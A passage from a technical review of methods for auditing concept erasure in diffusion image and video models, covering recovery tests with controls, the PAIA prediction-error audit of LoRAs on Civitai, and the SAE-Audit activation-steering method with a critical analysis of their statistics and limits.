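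Every erasure method in the study left some ability to produce the concept. Negative prompting was the easiest to undo, and a LoRA trained to erase the concept was the hardest. This ranking was partly predictable, because negative prompting and the study's activation-steering method leave the weights unchanged, so the original model's full ability was certain to remain. Only the LoRA results are evidence of how well changing the weights removes a concept from video.

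Xie and colleagues argue that any recovery must come from information already in the fixed weights. This claim is too strong, because the vector also carries information from the reference clips. They are more careful about failed recovery, which they say doesn't prove complete removal.

One difficulty is that the vector may learn the wrong thing. When the target is a dog, it can reduce the prediction error by producing grass and leashes. PROBE therefore adds a term that compares the model's estimate of the clean video with the reference clip, and removing the term made recovery worse. Xie and colleagues attribute the benefit to working with clean videos instead of noise. But the two kinds of prediction are equivalent, so their errors differ only by a factor:

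$$\lVert \hat{x}_0 - x_0\rVert^2 = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

The factor is 3 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$ and 99 at $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, so the extra term gives most weight to the noisiest steps, where the overall layout forms. This may be why the term helps to recover a dog instead of its surroundings.

In video, an erased concept can also return partway through a clip. Xie and colleagues plotted the average detection score for each frame and found that some concepts were absent at first and reappeared later. An auditor who checks only the opening frames would miss them, and averaging over all frames could hide them. A dog detected only in the last 10 of 50 frames gives an average detection rate of 20%, although anyone who watches to the end will see it.

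### Negative controls

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *TINA+* that an optimiser can make even an untrained diffusion network reproduce a chosen picture. A recovery test therefore needs a negative control, meaning the same test applied to a case where it should find nothing.

An untrained network is a useful but weak control, because it can't draw anything. A stricter control uses a concept that the original model never learned, such as a mascot designed for the audit. The edited model can still draw eyes, fur and hats, so this control shows how closely a test can reproduce a new concept by combining familiar parts.

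| Recovery test | Negative control |
|---|---|
| Optimised text vector | Fit a vector to the same number of mascot pictures |
| Covered picture | Cover mascot pictures in the same way, and score a plain grey patch too |
| Half-finished picture | Let the original model with a mascot LoRA start, and the edited model without that LoRA finish |
| Added noise | Make the same number of pictures with ordinary sampling, and choose among them in the same way |
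| Fine-tuning on the concept | Count the updates that the edited model needs to learn the mascot |

If an optimised vector brings back cats in 60% of pictures and the mascot in 15%, the edited network probably kept much of its knowledge of cats. If the mascot appears in 55%, the vector is supplying nearly all the information needed to draw the cats. The mascot should be about as hard to draw as a cat, because a simpler one, such as a plain yellow cube, would overstate how much the vector can supply for cats.

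A test that finds nothing needs a positive control, a concept the test should find. The auditor can fit a vector to foxes, which the edited model was supposed to keep. If foxes don't appear either, the model is too damaged or the search too weak for the absence of cats to show that the concept was erased.

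## Auditing a model without generating images

Recovery tests generate images, so their results depend on detectors, which are often wrong about images from edited models. An auditor who has the weights can instead add noise to existing images of the concept and measure how well the network predicts that noise. Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA) works this way. Yuan and colleagues built it to detect whether someone has taught a shared model a particular concept, and they report no tests on erased models.

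Shared models are hard to audit with prompts. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) report in *Deepfakes on Demand* that making a deepfake LoRA can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Yuan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 100,200 LoRAs from Civitai, a popular site for sharing models. Most descriptions gave no trigger word, and some gave invented ones, such as "ohwx", that an auditor would be unlikely to guess. The site relies mainly on labels that uploaders choose.

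### Comparing prediction errors

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of Pikachu lowers its error in predicting the noise added to those pictures. If the model has learned what Pikachu looks like, the error should also fall on pictures of him that were not in the training set. PAIA checks for this fall by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model:

1. Encode a reference picture as a latent and add known noise $\epsilon$ at level $t$.
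2. Record the base model's squared error in predicting that noise.
3. Record the fine-tuned model's error on the same noisy latent. In the noisier half of the levels, which come early in generation, give the fine-tuned model the base model's cross-attention weights.
4. Subtract the base model's error from the fine-tuned model's.
5. Repeat this at several noise levels, for about ten reference pictures and for 100 to 200 pictures of unrelated things.
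6. Train an outlier detector on the results for the unrelated pictures, and see whether the reference pictures stand out.

With $\theta$ for the base weights, $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned weights and $\theta''$ for the mixture in step 3, the quantity to average over the pictures is

$$\Delta_t = \begin{cases}\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 & \text{if } t\le T/2\\ \lVert\epsilon_{\theta''}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2 & \text{if } t> T/2\end{cases}$$

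where $p$ is whatever prompt the auditor uses. Yuan and colleagues call the average the conditional calibrated error. Without the swap of weights, it is simply the calibrated error. To compare noise levels, they divide it by the base model's error, which the formula leaves out.

These invented numbers for one picture of Pikachu show why the division matters:

| Noise level | Base model's error | Fine-tuned model's error | Difference | Relative difference |
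|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 200$ | 0.300 | 0.285 | −0.015 | −5% |
| $t = 800$ | 0.020 | 0.018 | −0.002 | −10% |

At level 800 the latent is almost all noise, so predicting the noise is easy and both errors are small. The raw difference between the two errors is 7.5 times as large at level 200 as at level 800, but the relative improvement is half as large. If the relative differences for pictures of other cartoon characters all lie between −2% and +3%, Pikachu stands out at both levels.

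### Why the prompt matters less in late steps

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger word has to use some other prompt. This does little harm in late denoising steps, where little noise remains, because the network's input already shows most of the picture. Yuan and colleagues support this claim with an analysis of cross-attention.

A prompt affects a position in the latent grid through the share of attention each of its tokens receives and through the token values, which are weighted by those shares. With only two tokens, whose shares are $s$ and $1-s$, a small change in how well they match the position moves the shares by an amount proportional to $s(1-s)$. This product is 0.25 when the shares are equal but only about 0.02 when one token has 98% of the attention. In the models that Yuan and colleagues measured, the marker that begins every prompt received nearly all the attention in late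 steps, so the shares hardly responded to the prompt.

The position still receives the marker's value, however. The paper describes the marker as the token that usually carries the most meaning, which would weaken the argument, because a new prompt would then bring a new value. But in Stable Diffusion's text encoder a token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. Nothing comes before the marker, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The conclusion therefore holds, for a better reason than the one in the paper. (The paper also proves that the output of cross-attention can't change faster than a certain rate as the prompt changes. The same limit applies at every noise level, so the proof doesn't show a decline.)

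Early denoising steps, which settle the layout, contain more evidence about the concept, but the prompt also influences them more. Step 3 therefore restores the base model's cross-attention, since a LoRA usually changes both cross-attention and self-attention. Both models then process the prompt through the same weights, and most of the remaining difference comes from the LoRA's changes to the image layers.

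The swap improved the results in most of the paper's comparisons. Prompts written by an image-captioning model worked almost as well as the original training prompts, while empty prompts and random phrases such as "best quality" did slightly worse.

### Finding the outliers

The outlier detector is an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits a set of points at random values. A point far from the rest ends up alone after a few splits. Training the detector requires no examples of the target, which helps when an auditor has fewer than ten.

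An Isolation Forest flags unusually high errors as well as unusually low ones. A LoRA for drawing cartoons may make the model worse at photographs. Photographs of an actor could then stand out from a set of unrelated cartoons even though the LoRA contains nothing about the actor. The auditor should therefore check that the error fell.

The choice of unrelated pictures matters for a similar reason. In controlled tests, Yuan and colleagues compared celebrities with other celebrities and cartoon characters with other cartoon characters. For practical use, they suggest rare images that a fine-tuned model is unlikely to generate. That seems less reliable, because after training on portraits, almost any portrait could stand out from pictures of, say, deep-sea fish. Pictures of the same general kind as the target are a better comparison.

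### Tests on models with known concepts

For the controlled tests, Yuan and colleagues trained LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters. They used half of each subject's pictures for training and kept the other half for the audit. Some models learned one subject, others two or three, and some learned a subject under an unrelated trigger word. The paper reports 320 models in total, though the settings it lists add up to 240.

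The three alternatives to PAIA generate pictures and then classify them. One uses captions of the reference pictures as prompts. The other two, PEZ and UnlearnDiff, search for a prompt automatically. The table shows their results for models trained on one celebrity, using an image classifier that Yuan and colleagues trained for the task. Recall is the share of concept-containing models that the method flags, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

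| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIA | 92% | 90% | 94% | 483 s, or 54 s for further concepts |
| PEZ | 75% | 75% | 76% | 1,162 s |
| UnlearnDiff | 58% | 55% | 92% | 2,010 s |
| Captions | 53% | 100% | 6% | 75 s |

UnlearnDiff's figures imply that it flagged about three quarters of the models that had not learned the celebrity. Some of those models may have been able to draw the celebrity anyway, because their base model, Stable Diffusion, already draws many famous people. A search for a prompt may find that ability. PAIA compares each model with its base, so it should not flag an ability they share.

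PAIA's accuracy on celebrities was 94% with unrelated trigger words, compared with 82% for the best alternative. On cartoon characters, PAIA's accuracy was 92% with either ordinary or unrelated trigger words, and its false-alarm rate was about 16%. The best alternative reached 79% with ordinary trigger words and 85% with unrelated ones. The number of subjects in a model made little difference.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of outlier detector. Replacing the Isolation Forest with a Gaussian mixture model, which flagged almost everything, lowered accuracy on celebrities to 53%. The comparison between detectors used the same kinds of models as the main results, so the 92% figure may be slightly optimistic for new models.

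Yuan and colleagues' claim that PAIA is 18 to 40 times faster than the alternatives is based on its 54-second running time, which applies when the auditor already has the model's errors on the unrelated pictures. Including the time to measure those errors, PAIA is 2.4 times as fast as PEZ for a single concept and slower than using captions. The auditor has to measure these errors again for every fine-tuned model, so the time saving comes from checking many concepts in one model. At the published speed, checking all 100,200 LoRAs for one concept would take about 560 days on one graphics card, and each additional concept would add about 63 days.

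### Results on Civitai

Yuan and colleagues then tested popular LoRAs from Civitai, all for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first version of the paper, from April 2025, has 690 of these models, and a later version gives 771. The figures below are for the 690. For each model, they ran PAIA on ten pictures of its subject and ten unrelated pictures. The paper gives only percentages, but these match the following whole numbers exactly if each model received one verdict on each set:

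| Subject | Models | Subjects missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 12 | 9 | 94.0% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 5 | 4 | 96.9% |
| Video games | 192 | 5 | 11 | 95.8% |
| Films | 179 | 11 | 15 | 92.7% |

Overall, PAIA missed 4.8% of the subjects and raised false alarms for 5.7% of the models. Both rates are slightly lower than for the celebrity models in the controlled tests, which is encouraging because people outside the study made these LoRAs with varied settings.

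The sample favours PAIA in some ways. The most downloaded LoRAs probably draw their subjects well, and the team removed style LoRAs. The paper also doesn't explain where the ten pictures of each subject came from. If they were the example pictures on the LoRA's page, many would be its own output, and it should be unusually good at predicting noise in those.

### When most flags are wrong

In these tests, half of the verdicts concerned a concept that the model had learned. On a sharing site, the share would be far smaller. If a share $\pi$ of models has the concept, and the audit has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the proportion of flags that are correct is

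$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

PAIA's results for celebrities correspond to flagging 47 of 50 models with the concept and 5 of 50 without it, which gives $r = 94\%$ and $f = 10\%$. If 1 model in 100 has the concept,

$$\frac{0.94\times 0.01}{0.94\times 0.01+0.10\times 0.99}\approx 0.087$$

so only about 9% of flags are correct, although precision in the test was 90%. Five false alarms in 50 is also a small count. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%, which would make between 22% and 4% of the flags correct. With the rates from Civitai, the figure is about 14.5%.

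One in 100 is a high share for any single character or person. Suppose 100 of the 100,200 LoRAs on Civitai could draw one particular actor. With the error rates from the Civitai test, PAIA would flag about 95 of them along with nearly 5,700 others. A site that deleted every flagged model would mostly delete models that couldn't draw the actor.

PAIA is much better at clearing models than at flagging them. With the celebrity rates and 1 model in 100 holding the concept, only about 1 in 1,500 of the models that pass would have it. A site could therefore use PAIA to decide which models need a slower check. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 94 correctly and 990 wrongly. Staff could then ask the uploaders of the flagged models for the trigger words and generate pictures. If this second check confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the wrong ones, about 85 correct flags and 20 wrong ones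 would remain.

### What PAIA can miss

PAIA compares a model with its base, so it detects what fine-tuning added. This is different from finding out whether the model can generate a concept, which is how Yuan and colleagues describe the task. For example, a LoRA for watercolours leaves Stable Diffusion's existing knowledge of a film star more or less intact, so the model's errors on her photographs would hardly change. The model would pass PAIA's audit, and users could still generate her in watercolour.

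Related concepts are the main source of failures in the Civitai test. Many involved subjects by the same creator or from the same film or series, such as *Star Wars*. A LoRA trained on one droid could also lower the error on another with similar panels and lights. Including other subjects from the same film among the unrelated pictures would show how much of the fall in error is specific to the target.

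People often load several LoRAs at once, for example one for a face and another for a costume, and a character may emerge only from the combination. PAIA's tests covered only one LoRA at a time. An auditor could add both LoRAs' changes to the base weights and test the result, but 100,200 LoRAs make about five billion pairs, and users can also vary the strength of each one. It therefore makes sense to test only the combinations that a site recommends or sells together.

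None of the models was designed to evade the audit. The unrelated trigger words hid the subject from a person guessing prompts, but the training still lowered the prediction error in the usual way. Someone who knew how PAIA works could try to train a model so that this drop stayed small. Yuan and colleagues leave that case to future work and note that stronger checks would probably make large-scale screening require more resources.

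The swap in step 3 also assumes separate cross-attention layers, which some newer models, such as FLUX, don't have. All of the published tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Turning the comparison round for erasure

For an erased concept, the original model takes the place of the base model, and the auditor looks for a rise in error instead of a fall. With $\theta$ now for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones, the relative rise is

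$$R_t(p)=\frac{\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2}{\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p)-\epsilon\rVert^2}$$

Yuan and colleagues did not try anything like this, so we can only infer how well it would work, using the formula and what is known about erasure methods.

The swap of cross-attention weights has to go. UCE, SPEED and ESD-x change only cross-attention, so putting the original weights back there would restore the original model exactly. The rise would be zero for every picture in the early half of generation, however thorough the erasure. The auditor should keep the edited weights everywhere and vary the prompt instead, using the concept's name in one run and the empty prompt in another. If the target is "cat" and foxes must stay, the results could be read like this:

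| Cats, prompt "cat" | Cats, empty prompt | Foxes, empty prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rises | No change | No change | The edit changed the response to the word |
| Error rises | Error rises | No change | The image layers have become worse at cats in particular |
| Error rises | Error rises | Error rises as much | The edit damaged the model generally |

The first two rows correspond to avoidance and destruction, the two mechanisms that Lu and colleagues propose. The prediction error, averaged over all noise levels with suitable weights, gives a bound on how likely the model is to produce a picture. The error with an empty prompt is therefore directly related to the unconditional likelihood, which destruction lowers.

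Even complete suppression may raise the error with the prompt "cat" only slightly. Suppose the original model's error on a noisy picture of a cat is 0.020 with the prompt "cat" and 0.022 with "dog". An edit that makes "cat" behave exactly like "dog" then raises the error by 10%, because the network can still get most of the information it needs from the cat in the noisy picture. The auditor can measure this rise in advance by giving the original model both prompts.

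A noised image of a cat still contains information about the cat, so an unchanged denoising error is weak evidence that the network can still generate cats from pure noise. At low noise levels, the cat is still visible and the network only has to clean up fur and edges, which it may have learned to do from images of foxes. Errors at higher noise levels are more informative because the network has to supply more of the cat itself.

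A large rise in error can also mislead. Gradient ascent trains a model to make this kind of error on captioned pictures of the target, so a rise with those captions would mainly confirm that the training had run. A model may also predict the noise less accurately and still produce a recognisable cat. The auditor would therefore have to check the measure against recovery tests on the same models before relying on it.

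There is no agreed example of a model from which a concept is known to be gone, so it is unclear how large a rise should count as removal. The mascot from the negative controls could help here. Start with a model that has never seen the mascot, teach it the mascot, and then erase it. The model before the teaching shows what complete removal would look like. If the error on mascot pictures is 0.030 at first, 0.024 after the teaching and 0.025 after the erasure, the erasure has undone only

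$$\frac{0.025-0.024}{0.030-0.024}\approx 17\%$$

of what the model had gained. A mascot learned in an afternoon may be easier to erase than cats, which the model learned from a huge number of pictures, so an erasure method that fails on the mascot probably won't remove cats, but one that succeeds still has to be tested on them.

An auditor can compare errors only for concepts they have pictures of, and few bodies may lawfully hold pictures of some prohibited content. *DriftScope* (Laria, 2026) presents a way to look for changes without choosing the concept first. The method optimises a soft prompt, a text input made of vectors that need not correspond to real words, to find which tokens account for the differences after a model has been adapted. It needs neither real pictures nor access to the model's internals. In an erasure audit, it might help find damage to concepts that nobody thought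 to put on the retention list.

Like the withheld test prompts, the reference pictures should stay secret until the audit is over. A developer who has them could train the edited model to make large errors only on those pictures.

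## Comparing activations before and after erasure

SAE-Audit, the method of Shi and colleagues, examines the activations inside the original and edited models, whereas PAIA measures only each model's prediction error on a picture and so can't show which part of the network an edit affected. SAE-Audit looks for features whose response to a concept weakened after erasure. It then adds the original model's response back into the edited model as it runs, without changing the weights or prompts, and checks whether the concept returns. The auditor needs the weights of both models but no reference pictures. Each combination of concept and erasure method takes about an hour and a half on four data-centre graphics cards.

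### Finding the features that weakened

Suppose UCE has erased cats from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The audit uses pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". Because the scene is the same, most of the difference between the two runs should concern cats. Shi and colleagues wrote 20 pairs covering five kinds of scene and ran each pair with ten seeds, for 200 cases in total. They used three kinds of scene to find the features, one to set the strength of the intervention and one to test it. For cats, the test scenes were close-ups. All five kinds used the same ten seeds, so the test combined new scenes with starting noise that had already been used in the earlier steps.

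A case counts only if it passes the three checks on finished images, which confirm that the original model draws the cat on request and the edited model doesn't. The audit goes ahead if at least 80 cases remain, including 16 for setting the strength and 16 for testing.

Both models then generate pictures from both prompts, and the auditor records activations from 38 blocks of the denoising network at every fifth step. The audit continues with only three blocks, the ones where the original model responds most clearly to cats. Let $\delta$ be a block's average activation for the cat prompt minus its average activation for the matching dog prompt, $h_{\text{dog}}$. Shi and colleagues ranked the blocks in two ways:

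$$\text{contrast} = \frac{\lVert\text{mean}(\delta)\rVert}{\lVert\text{std}(\delta)\rVert},\qquad \text{relative effect} = \frac{\lVert\text{mean}(\delta)\rVert}{\text{mean}\,\lVert h_{\text{dog}}\rVert}$$

The contrast rule gives a higher score to a block that responds consistently, and the relative rule gives a higher score to one whose response is large compared with its usual activity. The rules can rank two blocks in opposite orders. If the first block's average difference has length 3, with a spread of 1.5 and a usual activation length of 60, it scores 3/1.5 = 2 for contrast and 3/60 = 0.05 for relative effect. If the second block's average difference has length 8, with a spread of 8 and a usual activation length of 80, it scores 8/8 = 1 for contrast and 8/80 = 0.1 for relative effect.

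For each chosen block, the auditor trains a sparse autoencoder, similar to SAeUron's, on activations from the original model only. The auditor then freezes it and applies it to both the original and edited models. A separate autoencoder trained on the edited model would produce different features, with no simple way to match them to the original's.

Now let $d_i$ be the activation of feature $i$ for a cat prompt minus its activation for the matching dog prompt. Its mean is $\mu_{N,i}$ in the original model, where its standard deviation is $s_i$, and $\mu_{E,i}$ in the edited model. The audit calculates a specificity $A_i$, a persistence $R_i$ and a suppressed-feature score $V_i$:

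$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_{N,i}|}{s_i},\qquad R_i = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{sign}(\mu_{N,i})\,\mu_{E,i}}{|\mu_{N,i}|},\,0,\,1\right),\qquad V_i = A_i(1-R_i)$$

The published formulas also add a small constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero. If a feature's mean difference is 2.0 in the original model, with a spread of 0.5, its specificity is $2.0/0.5 = 4$. If the difference falls to 0.3 in the edited model, the persistence is $0.3/2.0 = 0.15$ and the score is $4 \times 0.85 = 3.4$. If it falls only to 1.8, the persistence is 0.9 and the score is 0.4. Clipping sets the persistence to 0 if the difference reverses and to 1 if it grows.

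A feature can have a high score and still be active after the edit. For example, if its activation averages 5.0 for cats and 3.0 for dogs before the edit, and 3.1 and 2.8 afterwards, it is still quite active but barely separates cats from dogs. The audit keeps the ten highest-scoring features in each block, 30 in all.

Each model responds to its own half-finished picture, which complicates the comparison. Once the edited model has begun to generate a sidewalk without a cat, a feature for cats' ears has nothing to respond to, even if the layer works exactly as before. Shi and colleagues tested this for cats and UCE by giving both models the same noisy latent, step and text. The chosen features still responded weakly, with a median persistence of 0.10, 0.03 and 0.13 in the three blocks. But a new ranking based on these shared inputs shared only 8 of its 30 features with the old one. The weakening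 therefore seems to be real, but which features make the list depends on how the auditor measures the weakening.

### Adding the original model's response

During generation, the audit changes the activation $h$ at each position in a chosen block to

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_{i\in S}\mu_{N,i}\,w_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen features, $w_i$ is the direction in the block's activations that corresponds to feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The feature in the example contributes 2.0 times its direction at $\alpha = 1$. The sum is the same for every prompt, seed, step and position in the picture. The auditor chooses the strength on the scenes set aside for that purpose, then keeps it fixed for the test.

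Adding anything to a network's activations can change the images it generates, so the audit repeats the test with a matched random direction. The random direction uses the same numbers as the audit's direction, shuffled and assigned to other features in the same blocks, and is added at the same strength. A concept counts as recovered if the share of test images in which the detector finds it is at least 20 percentage points higher with the audit's direction than with the random one, and a paired statistical test also shows higher detector scores with the audit's direction.

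SAeUron's steering pushed many activations far outside their normal range. SAE-Audit's intervention seems to disturb activations less, since on average 0.4% of activation values fell outside the edited model's usual range, compared with 0.2% without intervention. That check tests each value separately, so it could miss an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.4

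Shi and colleagues applied six methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure) to thirteen concepts, for a total of 78 concept-method pairs. Eleven pairs, seven of them with SPEED, had too few usable cases, mainly because the edited model still generated the concept. The table gives the results for the other 67.

| Kind of concept | Pairs audited | Recovered, contrast rule | Recovered, relative rule | Recovered under either rule |
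|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| Nudity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Artists' styles | 19 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Characters and logos | 20 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| All | 67 | 22 | 37 | 40 |

Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 pairs. The exceptions were cats and fire hydrants after ESD-u. Styles, characters and logos came back in only 14 of 39 pairs. Five of those 14 involved a style, and each time it was Georges Seurat's.

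The total of 40 takes the better of two attempts on the same test scenes, so it is a more lenient count than either 22 or 37. Shi and colleagues describe the whole experiment as exploratory. They looked at test results from a pilot before deciding how to average the feature responses, and they ran most of the relative-rule audits after seeing the contrast rule's results on the same scenes.

Recovery here also means only that a detector found the erased concept. The bicycle prompts in the test scenes asked for a person with a bicycle. After five of the methods, the relative-rule intervention led the detector to find a bicycle in every picture, but repeated bicycle frames filled the image. A detector found a person in at least 99% of the edited models' pictures before the intervention and in 1% after it. A measure based on CLIP suggests that the scene was preserved in 31 of the 40 recovered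 pairs.

Seurat painted in small dots, and the detector for his style chose from a list of 40 artists and five general labels. After ESD-x, it recognised his style in 94% of the pictures made with the intervention. When the team added "a pointillist painting" to the list, the figure fell to 19%, while the figure for the original model's pictures fell only from 88% to 75%. This suggests that the intervention restored the dots more than Seurat's style as a whole. The timing fits this reading. For most concepts, adding the direction only in the first half of the steps, when the layout forms, kept most of the effect. For Seurat after ESD-x, adding it only in the first half gave 6%, and adding it only in the second half gave 88%.

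### Two tests with settings fixed in advance

Shi and colleagues also ran two tests in which they fixed the direction, the strength and the detector threshold before generating any test pictures. In the first, they rebuilt the UCE audit for cats from public weights, because the earlier checkpoints and autoencoders were unavailable, and tested it on six new kinds of scene. In the second, they used Double Projections, a closed-form method, to erase English springer spaniels from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX. They kept every picture, including those where the original model failed to draw the animal.

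| Condition | Cats detected (Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE) | Springers detected (FLUX, Double Projections) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| Edited model | 0 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Edited model, random direction | 0 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Edited model, SAE-Audit direction | 7 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

The cat result is 14.6 percentage points above the random direction, below the 20-point threshold used in the main experiment. In that experiment, the same concept and method gave 76% against 0%. Part of the gap arises because the main experiment included only cases in which the original model drew a clear cat. A crude correction is to divide the 7 cats by the original model's 21, which gives 33%, still less than half the earlier rate.

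The effect on cats is unlikely to be pure chance, though. In seven pairs of pictures only the audit's direction produced a cat, and in none did only the random one. If the two directions were equally good and the pairs independent, a split that one-sided would occur once in 64 tries. (The 48 cases share six kinds of scene, so they aren't fully independent.)

The FLUX result is much weaker. A difference of three pictures in 48 could easily be chance, and the edited model already produced six detectable springers without any intervention. The detector's average probability for springers was 0.062 for the edited model, 0.107 with the random direction and 0.142 with the audit's direction. The random direction alone therefore produced more than half of the rise seen with the audit's direction. The remaining 0.035 has an interval of 0.013 to 0.066, so the audit's direction probably had a small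 effect. This test covers only one concept and one method, and the autoencoders had only 500 training steps instead of the usual 8,000.

Human judgments support the result for cats. Three people looked at 80 pictures from the audit of cat erasure with UCE, 20 for each condition. A majority recognised a cat in 18 pictures from the original model, 1 from the edited model, 2 with the random direction and 12 with the audit's direction. At least two people agreed that the picture showed a cat and that the rest of the scene matched the prompt in 10 of the pictures with the audit's direction, compared with 1 with the random direction. The intervention can therefore bring back recognisable cats in the right setting, at least for this pair of concept and erasure method.

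### What the added direction supplies

The direction comes from the original model, which can draw cats, so it may supply some of what makes the new picture a cat. The picture therefore doesn't prove that the edited model still stored the concept of a cat.

The two-number example of UCE shows the difficulty. The edit cut the output for "cat" from 2 to 0, and adding 2 back gives the later layers exactly what they used to receive. UCE did not change those layers, so they should respond much as before. A cat would appear even if those layers could draw only a generic furry animal and depended on the restored signal for the features that make it a cat.

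*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes the same problem in a toy network that compresses a list of features into a smaller hidden vector and then reconstructs them. The experimenters froze the part that forms the hidden vector and trained only the output side to suppress one feature, B. Moving a single number, B's bias, back towards its old value restored the output. The paper warns that this doesn't show that training tends to preserve hidden features, because freezing that part of the network guaranteed their preservation. Five of the six methods in the main SAE-Audit experiment changed only cross-attention in the versions that Shi and colleagues tested, so a similar caution applies to their results.

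ESD-u is the exception because it leaves cross-attention unchanged and changes the other layers. Under the relative rule, the audit recovered five of the thirteen concepts after ESD-u, including bicycles and trucks. These recoveries are more informative because ESD-u had changed the layers that had to turn the added signal into a picture.

Several of the experiments show how strongly information from the original model can affect the output by itself. Shi and colleagues added a cat direction built for ESD-x while running 40 prompts that asked for dogs. A detector found cats in 29 of the pictures, compared with 2 for the edited model alone and 3 with a random direction, and the number of pictures with a recognisable dog fell from 32 to 20. The direction therefore makes the model draw cats even when the prompt asks for something else.

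The autoencoder itself can also add cats to the pictures. Its training data came from the original model and included many cat pictures. When the team passed the UCE-edited model's activations through the autoencoder without adding a direction, the detector found cats in 16% to 34% of pictures, depending on how long the team had trained the autoencoder. The audit avoids this effect by adding back whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that only the chosen direction changes the activations.

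Monet's style is the clearest example of how this test can mislead. The team took the average difference between the original model's activations for Monet prompts and for neutral prompts, and added it to the ESD-u model's activations instead of choosing features. The detector then recognised Monet in 88% of pictures, compared with 47% of the original model's pictures for the same cases. The new pictures had Monet's brushwork but not his composition. Since the added direction made the detector recognise Monet more often than the original model did, it is probably adding the texture directly.

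The edited network also seems to contribute a good deal, because the added vector is identical at every position and so can't specify where the ears go or how the head joins the body. If the image shows a recognisable cat placed sensibly in the requested scene, the network must have produced that arrangement. It could have used information about cats that survived the erasure, or it could have combined the general shape of a dog or a fox with feline details supplied by the vector.

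Shi and colleagues leave three explanations open. The edit may have weakened a signal that the network can still use once it is strong enough, it may have blocked one route that the intervention bypasses, or the network may build the concept from the supplied information. The concept survived the edit under the first two explanations but may not have under the third. The audit measures how the edited model responds to a particular signal, and a strong response is compatible with all three.

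### When the concept doesn't return

A negative result applies only to the direction, blocks and strengths that the auditor tried. With ESD-u, the audit recovered none of the thirteen concepts when the contrast rule chose the blocks, but it recovered five when the relative rule chose different ones. An auditor who used only the contrast rule might have concluded that ESD-u had removed all thirteen. Changing the rule also changed the autoencoders, features and strengths, so the choice of blocks may not fully explain the difference.

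To find out whether the audit's failures came from its choice of features or its choice of blocks, the team ran a much more generous test on five pairs. At every step, they replaced the edited model's activations in the three chosen blocks with those the original model would have produced. This brought back the concepts that SAE-Audit had clearly recovered at those blocks, but it had no effect on Van Gogh after ESD-x, where the audit had also failed. Choosing better features would not have helped in that case because the audit was intervening in the wrong blocks.

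Other kinds of test also overturned many negative results. A text vector fitted to 25 pictures from the original model recovered 56 of the 67 pairs, compared with 22 for SAE-Audit under the contrast rule. Pikachu and Van Gogh were among the concepts that only the text vector recovered. Such a vector also supplies information, as earlier recovery tests showed. But because it restored Pikachu, SAE-Audit's failure to do so can't count as evidence of removal. For Monet, the text vector failed but the plain average difference worked.

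The range of strengths may also have been too small. In 31 of a subset of 72 audits, the best strength was the highest one available, so higher strengths might have recovered more concepts, but they might also have ruined more pictures. Some pictures with low detector scores were already filled with cat fur but showed no cat.

### Controls, and the one that is missing

The random direction controls for the possibility that any disturbance of the right size would restore the concept. This control matters most where the erasure was already fragile. For bicycles after SDErasure, the random direction alone raised the detection rate from 0% to 44%, so the audit's 81% under the contrast rule is much weaker evidence than it appears.

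Shi and colleagues compared several other directions, scaling each to the same size as the audit's own except the one based on SAeUron's score. The rates below are averages over the 67 pairs with the relative rule.

| Direction added to the edited model | Detection rate | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened features (SAE-Audit) | 40% | |
| Features chosen with SAeUron's score | 35% | Whether the choice has to take the edited model into account |
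| Features with the largest response in the original model | 22% | Whether a large response is enough |
| Average difference in activations, no autoencoder | 20% | Whether the autoencoder adds anything |
| Direction for another concept | 4% | Whether any real concept would do |
| Random features | 2% | Whether any push of this size would do |

Features whose response to the concept had survived the edit gave an average rate of 4% under the contrast rule, compared with 22% for the weakened features. That fits the idea behind the score, because supplying a signal that the model already has shouldn't change much.

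The auditor may not need to compare the two models at all. SAeUron's score measures how features respond to a concept without using the edited model, yet it came close to SAE-Audit in the table. In another comparison on the 48 new cat cases, with the same blocks and strength and with directions of equal size, features chosen with SAeUron's score produced 21 detected cats, the same number as the original model, and the weakened features produced 8.

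These controls all compare different directions in an edited model that could once draw cats, and none uses a model that never learned the concept. To find out how much of a cat image comes from the direction itself, the auditor would have to add the same direction to a network that can draw dogs, foxes and sofas but was never trained on cats. An untrained network, which Xiang and colleagues used as a control for a different test, is too weak a substitute.

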